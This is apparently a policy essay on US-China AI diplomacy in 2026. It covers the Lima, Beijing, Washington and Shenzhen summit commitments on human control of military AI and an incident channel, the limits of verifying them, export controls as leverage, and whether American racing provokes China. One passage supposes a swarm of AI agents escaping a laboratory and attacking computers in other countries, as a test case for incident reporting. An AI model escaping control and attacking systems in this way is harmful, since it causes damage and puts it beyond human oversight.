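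The one new claim from the Shenzhen meeting came from Bessent, who said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The official Chinese news agency's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but the report mentions no agreement about armed forces. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement, recorded by both governments, that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

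| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | What it obliges each side to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Keep AI from deciding on a launch | Almost nothing, since command systems are secret |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Governments hold talks on AI | Meet | Whether they met, which they did in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Meet again; set up the channel | Whether meetings happen; possibly whether a known incident led to a warning |
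| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military AI decisions, by Bessent's account | Keep a person involved in major operations | Almost nothing |

### How anyone could check

The military promise is the hardest to verify. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Human involvement can also mean very little. Police officers in Xinjiang took part in detentions but often just followed the computer's output, and someone who approves hundreds of machine-selected targets an hour is involved in much the same way. The two governments could explain their rules to each other or invite observers to exercises, but neither would show much about what an army would do in a war.

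Both sides may keep the promise even without verification, because neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. The agreement may therefore be useful, but it is a poor guide to harder bargains. A government could gain a lot by cheating on a limit on frontier development, so such a limit would need much better verification.

Compliance with the incident channel is somewhat easier to check. If a swarm of AI agents escapes from a Chinese laboratory and attacks computers in other countries, the victims will have evidence, and American officials will know whether Beijing warned them. But if an incident stays inside a laboratory, other countries will have no such evidence, and the laboratory's government will be tempted to keep quiet because a report would reveal a weakness and what the model can do.

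A channel is also useless if one side refuses to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Similar disputes could interrupt the AI dialogue, because it began within the trade negotiations and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. One advantage of the arrangement is that Bessent and He have more authority than the diplomats and technical experts who usually conduct such talks.

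### Whether China bargains only when it is behind

Anthropic holds that China is more likely to cooperate on safety when the United States has a large advantage. In 2026, when its best models were only months behind American ones, China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, so a narrow lead does not rule out talks. In May 2024, when the American lead in models was probably larger, officials from the two countries met in Geneva to discuss AI but announced no concrete agreement.

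Anthropic could fairly reply that a channel without rules is not serious bargaining, and could add that China was still far behind in compute. But if a large compute advantage is enough, the United States already has the leverage Anthropic wants, and that leverage has not produced the bargain.

Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators believe the reverse, that Washington was interested in AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each side can therefore take the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness and a reason to wait for better terms.

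There is better evidence that export controls push China to negotiate. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and controls and to buy time. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero makes a similar point about Shenzhen, saying that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". The controls therefore give the United States leverage, but China wants looser controls in return.

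That creates a difficulty for Amodei, who wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, Beijing can't get them eased by agreeing. If Washington relaxes them in exchange for limits on dangerous development, it gives up some of the lead that gave it leverage. Washington could instead threaten tighter controls, but China can make threats too. China had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American industry needs, and the suspension was due to end in late November. Days before the Shenzhen summit, its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest chip restrictions.

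If Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of AI, as the Qiushi essay hints, they would have reason to negotiate at parity too.

In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Washington does not seem to have offered China a stronger agreement, so the lack of one is weak evidence about what China would accept. Even without a stronger agreement, the talks may help the United States avoid surprise, whether or not it leads in AI. Former American officials told Chow that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

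### Whether American efforts make China race

Opponents of racing predict that if the United States tries to stay ahead, China will conclude that it has to race too. So far the visible response has been milder. A month after Trump's Action Plan declared a race for global dominance, the State Council launched a programme to spread the use of AI. New chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, and Xi still greeted Trump at the airport. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had not done that for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

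A warm welcome requires little commitment, however, and the prediction is about decisions that would take years to become visible and that Beijing would probably hide. Eddie Wu's speech about superintelligence came two months after the Action Plan, and nobody outside Alibaba can say whether the plan influenced it. The record is too short to refute the prediction, but it counts against the strongest version, in which each American step quickly provokes a matching Chinese one.

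The prediction has been more accurate in chipmaking, where the controls have probably made Beijing's existing drive for its own chips more urgent. Although this drive is not a race to superintelligence, it would leave China much better able to race later if its leaders changed their minds, and the controls would constrain it less by then. If China will eventually catch up in chips, as Amodei expects, Beijing has some reason to delay any binding agreement until then, and Washington has a reason to seek one sooner.
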